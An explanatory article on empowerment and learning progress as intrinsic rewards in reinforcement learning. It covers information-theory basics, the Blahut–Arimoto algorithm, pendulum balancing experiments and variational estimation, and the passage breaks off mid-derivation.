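# Empowerment and learning progress as intrinsic objectives for agents

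## What an intrinsic reward is and what curiosity means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Usually a person writes the rule for computing that number to fit a task, basing it on something like the score in a game or the distance left to a goal. An intrinsic reward needs no such task because the agent's software computes it from the agent's own experience, or from models learned from that experience. Two examples are empowerment and learning progress. Empowerment is high where an agent's actions can reliably bring about many different outcomes. Learning progress is high where the agent is getting better at predicting something or at reaching a goal.

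The idea came from psychology. In the 1950s psychologists were trying to explain why animals explore and handle objects when no food is at stake, and they first proposed new drives alongside hunger and pain. The roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, recount how Robert White criticized this approach in 1959 because exploration, unlike hunger, isn't a response to a disturbance in the body. White held that people look for effective interaction with their surroundings. Daniel Berlyne focused instead on properties of the stimulus, such as novelty, surprise and complexity, and observed that intermediate novelty was the most rewarding. Computational work still uses both ideas.

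### The loop of action and reward

At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Since an action may pay off only much later, the agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

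$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 0.90 when it is 0.99, so an agent with a discount factor near 1 gives more weight to distant rewards.

This loop works the same way wherever the reward comes from. A designer can replace the task reward with an intrinsic one, or add the two together as $r = r^{\text{task}} + \eta\, r^{\text{intrinsic}}$, where $\eta$ weights the intrinsic reward. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding them changes the problem, and if the intrinsic part never fades, the policy that maximises the sum may not be the best policy for the task. They therefore want a bonus that shrinks to zero as the agent comes to know its environment. Without a task reward,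 the bonus has no task objective to distort, but the agent's behaviour then depends on the intrinsic reward alone.

### Why designers want a reward without a task

Some task rewards are too rare to learn from. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that became a standard test, the player scores only by finding an object or reaching the exit of a room, and either takes a long series of specific moves. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) explains that an agent trying actions at random almost never completes the series, so it almost never sees a reward. The designer can add smaller rewards along the way, but this takes expert knowledge and often produces behaviour nobody intended. In navigation, for example, a good step-by-step reward would be the length of the shortest remaining path, but anyone who can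 compute that has already solved the problem. Even when the agent learns the task, the behaviour rarely carries over to another one.

Roboticists faced the same problem because a robot that learns throughout its life should end up able to do thousands of things. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) judged it impractical to write a reward function and a graded series of easier practice versions for each one. They added that people are poor judges of what will be easy for a learning machine. When Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005, they had a similar objection to ordinary utility functions, because someone has to design and tweak a new one for every case.

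Researchers hope that training an agent without a task will help it do better on a task it is given later. They call this later task a downstream task and use it to test whether the earlier training helped.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, using a test they take from Berlyne, call a reward intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information regardless of what the pieces mean. Surprise is intrinsic by this definition because any signal can be surprising. Empowerment and learning progress also qualify, since one can compute either without knowing what any sensor measures. A reward that comes from inside the agent's body is not necessarily intrinsic. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs low gets its reward from an internal sensor, but that reward is not intrinsic because its designer had to know which channel carries the battery reading and that a low value is bad.

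### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Researchers measure empowerment, and some forms of curiosity, in bits. Three quantities from information theory are enough to follow them.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since guessing heads is usually right. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits.

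Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another, on average:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If someone tosses a fair coin and a clerk writes down the result, getting it wrong one time in ten, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin before reading the note. Afterwards, the odds are nine to one that the note is right, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The note therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. It would carry none if the clerk were wrong half the time, but the full bit if the clerk were wrong every time, because the reader could reverse the result.

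Now treat the clerk as a channel, with the coin as input and the note as output. The clerk's error rate is fixed, but the sender can choose how often to put in heads. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any such choice achieves:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

If the input coin lands heads nine times in ten, the note conveys only 0.21 bits, because the result is already fairly predictable. An even split conveys the most, 0.53 bits, which is the channel's capacity.

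The gap between capacity and the mutual information under a poorly chosen action distribution can be much larger. The slides *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2011) give the example of an agent with 101 actions, of which 100 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, its actions and the resulting state share 0.055 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because it rarely picks the last action. If it picks that action half the time, they share 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, which is the capacity for two outcomes that the agent can select at will. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's next $n$ actions to what it senses afterwards.

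### Broad and narrow curiosity

Writers on intrinsic reward differ widely in what they count as "curiosity". Caron and colleagues treat "intrinsic curiosity" as a synonym for intrinsic motivation, so they include empowerment. Others use the word less broadly but still include learning progress. Oudeyer and colleagues gave the name Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity to a system that rewards learning progress, and Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, also count learning progress among the curiosity methods. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) likewise presents the field's history as a move from rewarding prediction error to rewarding the rate at which the error falls. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a drive to resolve uncertainty, which researchers then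 formalised as expected information gain.

From here on, "curiosity" covers only rewards for surprise, novelty and information gain, not learning progress. Empowerment and learning progress contrast with these three rewards.

Surprise-based curiosity rewards observations that the agent's model predicts badly. If $f$ is the learned model, the reward is the size of its error:

$$r_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

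A novelty bonus rewards what the agent has rarely met. With $N$ as the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state, a simple version is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N(s_t, a_t)}$$

Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. Write $\theta$ for the unknown facts about the world and $D$ for the data so far:

$$r_t = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[H(\theta \mid D, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

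This is the mutual information between the unknown facts and the next observation.

Surprise and novelty are different, although everyday speech often treats them as the same. A person who knows that a door leads to a room they have never entered will not be surprised by where it leads, but the room will still be new to them. In *Novelty is not surprise*, a 2021 study of people finding their way through a sequence of choices, novelty-seeking explained the participants' exploration better than surprise-seeking did. Novelty is more closely related to information gain than to surprise. Caron and colleagues cite a result by Bellemare and others that a count-based bonus can be interpreted as the information gain of an agent learning how often each observation occurs.

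The formulas give different rewards when an agent pulls a lever that tosses a fair coin and its model learns to predict the toss as a number, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so the surprise reward never falls. The novelty bonus for pulling the lever drops from 1 at the first pull to 0.01 at the hundredth. If the agent starts with no idea of the coin's bias, its expected information gain also drops, from about 0.28 bits at the first toss to less than 0.01 bits by the hundredth.

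The surprise-seeking agent will keep pulling the lever as long as nothing else offers it a larger prediction error. This attraction to random signals that can never be learned is called the noisy-TV problem, and the standard example is an agent watching television static, where it can never learn to predict the next frame. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits Schmidhuber with raising the difficulty as early as 1991 and describes robust exploration near such a source as still an open problem. Caron and colleagues attribute the problem to the failure of prediction error to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which remains however much data the agent collects.

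The signal doesn't have to be random. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that finds it rewarding to run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so it is effectively noise to this learner. They note that such behaviour can be dangerous as well as unproductive.

Counting doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it depends on which observations the agent treats as the same. No two frames of static match pixel for pixel, so an agent that counted raw frames would treat every one as new. Meng and Cui compress each image into a short description before estimating how rare it is.

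### Motives about knowledge and motives about competence

*What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) divides intrinsic motivations mainly into knowledge-based and competence-based types, a typology that later work still uses. In the knowledge-based type, the reward depends on how what the agent sensed compares with what it expected to sense. In the competence-based type, the agent sets itself a goal, tries to reach it within a time limit, and receives a reward based on how far off it ended up. When Oudeyer and Kaplan restated the scheme a year later, they also described a small class of morphological motivations, which reward patterns among signals present at the same moment, such as several sensors changing in step.

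The division matters because the ability to predict something is only loosely connected to the ability to bring it about. A tide table, for example, predicts the tides very accurately but gives nobody control over them. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore expected the two families to produce quite different behaviour, though hardly anyone had built a competence-based system at the time.

In the typology, rewards for surprise, novelty and information gain are all knowledge-based. So is a reward for situations that the agent predicts well, which would draw it towards the familiar, so an intrinsic reward need not make an agent explore. Learning progress can fall under either knowledge or competence. It falls under knowledge when it measures the drop in the agent's prediction error, and under competence, where it is usually called competence progress, when it measures the agent's improvement at reaching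 its own goals.

Empowerment is harder to classify because it fits neither family well. Oudeyer and Kaplan put it under knowledge, which seems odd for a measure of control, since they trace the competence family back to White, whose theme was effective interaction with the world. Their definitions explain the choice, because empowerment involves no self-set goal and no check on whether the agent reached one, and computing it requires probabilities of what will follow each action, which is a kind of knowledge. But an agent that already has a perfect model of a predictable world earns nothing more from surprise, information gain or learning progress, while its empowerment is as high as the world and its own body allow.

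## Empowerment: the definition and what it rewards

How much control a world and a body allow is something one can calculate, in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated the agent as the sender of a message to itself. The agent writes the message with its actions, the environment carries it, and the agent reads it from its own sensor some steps later. Empowerment is the largest number of bits that can get through:

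$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n \mid s)$$

$s$ is the state the agent starts from, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are its next $n$ actions, and $O_n$ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The number of steps $n$ is the horizon. The probabilities $p$ apply to whole sequences of actions. An agent with four possible actions at each step and a horizon of three steps has 64 possible sequences, and the maximum is over every way of distributing probability among them. If all 64 lead to the same reading, empowerment is zero.

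### Why empowerment belongs to a state and not to a policy

For this calculation, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will", which can pick any sequence of actions regardless of what its sensors have shown. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. The freedom matters because actions and sensor readings can be correlated even when the actions don't affect the readings. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. The turn shows which room the agent is in, but it did not put the agent there. If the actions are chosen independently of everything else, any information about them that reaches the sensor must have come through the agent's influence.

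The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula. Once the maximum is taken, empowerment depends only on the probability of each reading after each action sequence, which is determined by the state, the environment and the body. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) therefore treats empowerment as a physical capability of the body, and notes that a particular controller may achieve less. For example, a goalkeeper in the middle of the goal can reach either side, even if he stands still.

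Because empowerment is a maximum over action probabilities, an agent can't raise the empowerment of its present state by behaving differently there. It can move to a state with more empowerment or acquire better sensors and actuators. The probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to measure the state, and the agent doesn't act them out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world. A typical controller then calculates the empowerment of each state it could reach in one step and takes the action that leads to the highest value.

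Empowerment also depends on how much of the state the agent knows. Suppose a lamp's switch has normal wiring half the time and reversed wiring the other half. An agent that knows the wiring has 1 bit of control over the lamp, but one that doesn't has 0 bits, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever it does. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this effect with a robot dog that tilted its head at random while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. A book was there part of the time. Tilting the head affected the reading differently when the book was there, so knowing whether it was there raised the robot's empowerment.

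### Variety minus unpredictability

The mutual information in the definition splits into two parts:

$$I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n \mid s) = H(O_n \mid s) - H(O_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n, s)$$

The first term is the variety of readings that the agent's choices produce. The second is how unpredictable the reading remains to someone who knows which sequence the agent chose. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach.

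Suppose an agent can see its own position on a grid and can move up, down, left or right. From an open cell it can reach four others, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The agent reaches the full 1.58 bits by choosing each open move with probability one third and splitting the remaining third between the two blocked moves. Choosing all four moves equally often would leave it in the corner half the time and give only 1.5 bits.

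Noise lowers empowerment by increasing the second term. If a light switch misfires 10% of the time, leaving the light in the opposite state to the one the agent chose, the variety is 1 bit but 0.47 bits of unpredictability remain, so empowerment is about 0.53 bits. This is the same as the capacity of the clerk's note because the two channels have the same error rate.

Now suppose the agent can pull a lever left or right, and either way the lever tosses a fair coin. Variety and unpredictability are both 1 bit, so empowerment, the difference between them, is zero. Random signals that would hold a surprise-seeking agent's attention forever give an empowerment-seeking agent no reward if its actions cannot influence them. But a panel with many settings that all work reliably gives very high empowerment, so an agent can get stuck there.

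### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are noisy, the best action probabilities are usually not obvious. In 1972, Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto separately published a method for finding them, and most exact calculations of empowerment use it.

Consider a lamp that is off and an agent that can either wait or press a faulty button. Waiting leaves the lamp off. Pressing turns it on half the time and otherwise does nothing. The agent needs to press sometimes to produce any variety, but pressing is also the only source of noise. The algorithm finds the best balance like this:

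1. Start with any probabilities that are all above zero, such as 0.5 for waiting and 0.5 for pressing.
2. Work out how often each reading would occur overall. Here the lamp is on with probability 0.25 and off with probability 0.75.
3. For each action, measure how far its own readings depart from that overall mixture:

$$d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a, s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a, s)}{p(o \mid s)}$$

   For waiting this is $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. For pressing it is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 0.208$.

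4. Average these values, weighting each by its action's probability. The result, 0.311 bits, is the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that they add up to 1. Waiting rises to 0.536 and pressing falls to 0.464.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate barely changes.

| Round | Probability of pressing | $d$ for waiting | $d$ for pressing | Estimate (bits) |
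|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Each round moves probability towards the action whose results stand out more. At the limit the two actions stand out equally, so no further shift would help. The agent should press two times in five, and its empowerment is 0.322 bits. Salge and colleagues explain that every starting probability must be above zero, because step 5 only multiplies and so could never raise a probability from zero.

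For longer horizons the same steps apply, with each whole sequence of actions treated as one action. Equal probabilities hid most of the agent's control in the earlier example with 101 actions, and they can become more misleading as the horizon grows. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone describe a world of three states, one of which is a trap. In one of the other states, the agent has two actions with different results. Over five steps it has 32 sequences, many of which end in the trap. With equal probabilities the agent appears to have only 1.14 effective outcomes, while maximizing over the probabilities gives 2.

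Five actions over ten steps already make nearly ten million possible sequences, so for larger problems researchers use approximations, including neural networks.

### Actions that only work together

Adding up one-step values would avoid long sequences, but it can miss control entirely. In an example from Belikov, an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1. The sensor reads 0 until both are made, then reads 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (the XOR operation).

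The first choice changes nothing that the agent can see at the next step, so it contributes 0 bits. If the agent made that choice by a fair coin toss and kept no record of it, the final reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent chooses second, so the second choice also contributes 0 bits. But an agent that plans both choices together can produce either reading, by choosing 0 and 0 or 0 and 1, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit even though the one-step values sum to 0.

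If the agent remembers its first choice, it knows exactly what the second will do, and a one-step calculation at that point recovers the missing bit. One-step sums fail when the current observation omits something that earlier actions set up.

### Sequences fixed in advance and actions that use feedback

Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 definition is "open-loop", meaning the agent commits to all $n$ actions before taking the first. In a "closed-loop" version, it can read its sensor along the way and change its later actions.

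Feedback can greatly increase empowerment. Suppose a switch is equally likely to have normal or reversed wiring, and a label shows which only after the agent's first action. If the agent must fix its sequence of actions in advance, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whichever sequence it chooses, so the lamp's final state carries 0 bits of information about that choice. If the agent can read the label before its second action, it can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

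To measure control with feedback, Philippe Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information, which counts only what actions tell about observations that come after them:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n} \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, O_t \mid O_1,\dots,O_{t-1}, s)$$

The restriction stops an agent from getting credit for copying. If it sees a random card and then repeats the card's colour, its action matches the card perfectly but did not influence it.

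Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explain why the closed-loop value, measured over the whole series of states, is never below the open-loop value. An agent with access to feedback can ignore it, so it can still choose any fixed sequence of actions. For fixed sequences, directed information equals mutual information. The series of states includes the final state, so it carries at least as much information as the final state alone.

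Part of the gap between the two values may come from observing every step rather than from feedback. On an open grid with five actions (four moves and staying put), an agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits, but it can follow 25 different paths, which gives 4.64 bits.

Most of the work that Salge and colleagues reviewed in 2013 was open-loop. They expected feedback to add a lot of computation and make little difference in most situations. Theorists have since moved towards the more general version, which includes feedback. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) extends empowerment to feedback policies, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from directed information.

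### How the horizon, sensors and actions change the answer

Someone has to choose the horizon, the sensors and the actions before empowerment can be calculated. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* varies the horizon and the sensors in small grid worlds, keeping the same five actions.

On an open grid the agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps, so its empowerment is the same everywhere and grows slowly with the horizon. Walls make empowerment vary between cells. In a maze of 100 cells, one-step empowerment depended only on the walls right next to the agent and ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in the open. The range was 3.46 to 5.52 bits with five steps and 4.50 to 6.41 bits with ten. At ten steps, the cells with high empowerment were mostly those with a short average distance to all the others, which makes them good places to wait when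 the destination is unknown.

A longer horizon isn't always better. Once the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, every cell scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, so empowerment doesn't favor any of them. Cells also score equally if the sensor records too much. An agent that could sense every action it had ever taken could tell all its action sequences apart wherever it was. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which beings that know everything and can do everything see no structure in the world.

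Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the open grid and measured empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocked some paths and lowered empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and see where it went, empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 different combinations of agent and box positions. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box, because the agent couldn't detect the changes it made by pushing.

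The choice of sensor therefore determines what counts as a different outcome. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one outcome if the sensor registers only the page, but as two if it also registers the hands. A designer can steer an agent by choosing what the sensor registers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a term in the formula that selects which parts of the future state the agent should seek to control.

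Adding an action can never reduce empowerment, because the agent can leave it unused, but the new action helps only if it leads to readings that the agent can tell apart from the rest. Real actions also use energy. Takahashi and Hayashi limit the expected energy and maximise only over action probabilities that stay within that limit, so an action that uses a lot of energy has to produce enough distinct results to justify including it.

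### Evolving sensors and actions

Because empowerment depends on an agent's body, it can also guide the body's design. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues used it to evolve a sensor for an agent on an endless grid. A source at the centre sent out a signal that weakened with the square of the distance. The agent could stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors, placed anywhere in a 21-by-21-cell square around the agent, and reported only which detector picked up the strongest signal.

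An evolutionary algorithm began with five random layouts. In each generation it added or removed detectors at random, scored each layout by the agent's four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty per detector, and kept the five best. The researchers ran it at least ten times for each starting position, with 1,000 generations per run. In a second experiment they kept the sensor fixed and evolved up to ten actions. The sensor had 16 possible readings, which gave a rough direction to the source. Each action could move the agent at most four cells horizontally and four vertically.

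| Agent's starting position, relative to the source | Best evolved sensor (bits) | Best evolved actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

The highest values, $\log_2 20 = 4.322$ and $\log_2 16 = 4$, are the most the sensors could report. Far from the source, four small steps change the signal too little to produce every possible reading.

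The layout of the sensor also changed with distance from the source, although the algorithm was given no information about positions or directions. Near the source, the detectors formed a cluster that gave the agent the source's approximate position. Farther away, they formed an arc that gave only its direction. In their 2008 paper, the researchers moved the starting position outwards one cell at a time and found that the switch came at about 12 cells.

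Evolving the actions gave much more varied results, with many sets tied for best. Near the source, four actions were enough to control the sensor completely. Farther out, the algorithm cut the set to two or three actions, but when longer jumps were allowed, the agent reached the full 4 bits at all six positions.

These experiments tested whether empowerment produces bodies suited to a place, but not whether those bodies help an animal survive. Klyubin and colleagues describe a case where empowerment could preserve traits that don't aid survival. An animal living in complete darkness would lose its eyes if they took resources to maintain. But if it could produce a flash that its eyes could see, empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing was useful.

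### Balancing a pendulum

Jung and colleagues asked what an agent does when it simply moves towards higher empowerment. They simulated a one-metre, one-kilogram pole attached at one end to a motor. The pole starts hanging straight down. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent can only get it upright by swinging it back and forth to build up speed.

The agent could apply five torques: −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5 newton-metres. It knew the laws of motion but had no goal. At each step it predicted the state each torque would lead to, calculated that state's empowerment over the 125 possible sequences of three torques, and applied the torque that led to the highest empowerment. The researchers added a little random noise to the predicted movements. Without the noise, almost every sequence would have ended in a slightly different position, and all states would have scored equally.

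The agent swung the pole up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. Its movements nearly matched those of an optimal controller built to bring the pole upright as fast as possible. The agent seeks the upright position because it is unstable. Small differences in torque there soon lead to very different angles and speeds, whereas gravity pulls a hanging pole back towards the same place.

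Klyubin and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2008 with a pole hinged to a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and its empowerment measured only its influence on the pole's angle ten steps later. The agent balanced the pole, although empowerment was about 0.07 bits higher when the pole was leaning to one side and swinging back towards the vertical than when it was upright. The agent had no way to reach those leaning states and stay in them.

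Jung and colleagues also tried the pendulum with an agent that had to learn the laws of motion while acting. It settled into balancing after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard algorithm that received an explicit cost function for the task, took 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states, but ended with somewhat better performance. Empowerment was only part of the reason for the agent's speed. The agent's model generalised from a few examples, while RMAX had to visit nearly every cell of its grid. The agent also had an extra rule that made it explore by raising the score of actions whose results it was unsure about.

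The researchers set the horizon, step length and noise level for each machine by trial and error. For the acrobot, a two-part model of a gymnast that has to swing up into a handstand, two torques were not enough to keep it balanced, so they added a ready-made balancing controller as a third action. Empowerment still had to bring the acrobot close enough to a handstand for that controller to work.

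In all these tasks the agent ended up in the state an engineer would have chosen as the goal. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. If someone wanted the pole held at an angle, an agent maximising empowerment would still push it upright.

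## Estimating empowerment when it cannot be computed exactly

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence of actions. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give its computational complexity as roughly $N^K S^2$ for $N$ actions, a horizon of $K$ steps and $S$ states. For five actions over five steps in a maze of 400 cells, that is about 500 million operations, which a computer can manage. But each extra step multiplies the number of operations by five, and the number of states becomes enormous if the agent observes the world as images. A black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible versions, a number with 121 digits.

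The probabilities are usually unknown too. An agent could learn a model that predicts what follows each action, but accurate models were hard to learn, so Mohamed and Rezende looked for a way to estimate empowerment directly from the agent's experience.

### Guessing the action from its result

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so instead of asking how well an action predicts its result, one can ask how well the result identifies the action:

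$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is the variety of the agent's actions, which the agent can calculate from its own policy $\pi$. The second is the uncertainty that remains about an action once the states before and after it are known. Calculating this exactly requires the true probability of each action given both states, $p(a \mid s, s')$, which the agent doesn't have. Instead, it trains an inverse model $q(a \mid s, s')$ to predict the action. The training is easy to set up because the agent can use the action it took as the label.

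Putting $q$ in place of $p$ gives

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's guesses depart from the true probabilities. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a quantity that is at most the mutual information. This is called a variational lower bound, and Mohamed and Rezende took it from earlier work by Barber and Agakov. In the one-step version that Belikov describes, the agent receives the part inside the first brackets as its reward:

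$$r = \log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The reward is high when the agent takes an action that was hard to predict beforehand but is easy to recognise from its result.

Two gaps separate the average reward from true empowerment:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;\le\; I_\pi(A; S' \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The left-hand gap comes from errors in the inverse model, and the right-hand gap from the policy, which may not choose actions with the probabilities that achieve channel capacity. Both appear in the grid corner from the previous section, where two of the four moves hit walls and empowerment is 1.58 bits. Suppose the agent chooses all four moves equally often. After an open move, a good inverse model assigns that move probability 1, and the reward is $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits. After a blocked move, it assigns each of the two blocked moves probability 0.5, and the reward is 1 bit. The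 average reward is 1.5 bits, which is 0.08 bits below empowerment because of the policy. If the model instead assigns the two blocked moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its error lowers the average reward by a further 0.37 bits, to 1.13 bits.

Training $q$ for longer narrows the left-hand gap. Narrowing the other gap requires changing the policy, which here is used both to measure the agent's control and to choose its actions. Rewarding the policy therefore pushes the agent to vary its actions in recognisable ways and to move to states where more variation is possible.

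One could instead train models to predict the next state, but Belikov considers this much harder than predicting the action. An agent in an open grid cell can move to any of four cells, but only one action explains each move. A simple model that predicts a single bell curve would centre it between the four cells, where the agent never goes.

### What Mohamed and Rezende's agents did

Mohamed and Rezende used an inverse model that predicted a whole sequence of five actions. They calculated the best probabilities for those sequences only to measure empowerment, and the agent did not have to follow them. For a fixed $q$, the best probability of each sequence is proportional to a weight, which in a deterministic world is $q$ itself. The empowerment estimate is the logarithm of the sum of the weights. In the corner, with single moves as the sequences, the weights are 1 for each open move and 0.5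 for each blocked one. They add up to 3, so the estimate is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, which matches the exact value.

Adding up the weights of all sequences would be too slow in a large problem, so the researchers trained another network to estimate the logarithm of the sum from the current state alone. The agent could then estimate a state's empowerment in a single pass through this network. It chose the action expected to lead to the highest estimate.

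The estimates were compared with exact values in three small static mazes: a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of connected rooms. Each maze had at most 400 states, and the networks received only 20-by-20-pixel images. Both methods found the highest empowerment at the centre of the room, at the centre of the cross and near the doors. In the two-room maze, a line with a slope of 1 fitted the estimated values against the exact ones with an $R^2$ of 0.90. The line lay 0.083 nats too low, and an error in that direction is expected because the estimate is a lower bound.

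Larger tests had no exact values to compare against, so they could show only whether the behaviour looked sensible. In a maze filling with lava, which reset the agent when it reached it, the agent walled itself off with bricks. In another test, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door that the key opened. In a simulation with continuous movement, the agent learned to escape a predator. The agent received no reward for surviving or opening doors, but the designers had chosen worlds where losing control coincided with failing.

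### When continuous actions give infinite empowerment

Real-valued actions create a problem that grid worlds don't have. Suppose an agent's next position equals its push plus some random noise. If both follow bell curves, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for the push and $\nu$ for the noise, then

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\nu = 0.1$, this is 3.3 bits. Reducing the noise to 0.001 raises it to 10 bits, and with no noise it is infinite, because the position then determines the push to an unlimited number of decimal places. Those extra digits have no practical use to the agent. Belikov's remedy is to add noise to the observations or actions so that the inverse model can't recover the action perfectly. Simulators often have no natural noise, so the designer must decide how small a difference should count.

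The agent can also increase this reward by making its actions larger. Pushing ten times as hard adds another 3.3 bits, so a policy trained on the reward learns to push harder even if it never reaches a better state. Limiting the range or power of the actions prevents this.

Dividing positions into bins avoids infinite empowerment values but creates errors. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.0, every move leaves the agent in the same bin. At 1.5, moving left or right puts it in different bins, so the agent appears to have more control there, although the line is the same everywhere.

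### Treating the world as linear for a moment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of empowerment in the continuous domain*, introduced a faster method that includes both noise and a power limit. It assumes that small changes in the actions cause proportional changes in the final state:

$$S = TA + Z$$

$A$ contains the agent's actions over the whole horizon, $Z$ is Gaussian noise, and the matrix $T$ records how strongly each action affects each part of the final state. A standard matrix operation, singular value decomposition, separates $T$ into independent channels. If channel $i$ multiplies the power put into it by $g_i$, measured relative to the noise, then

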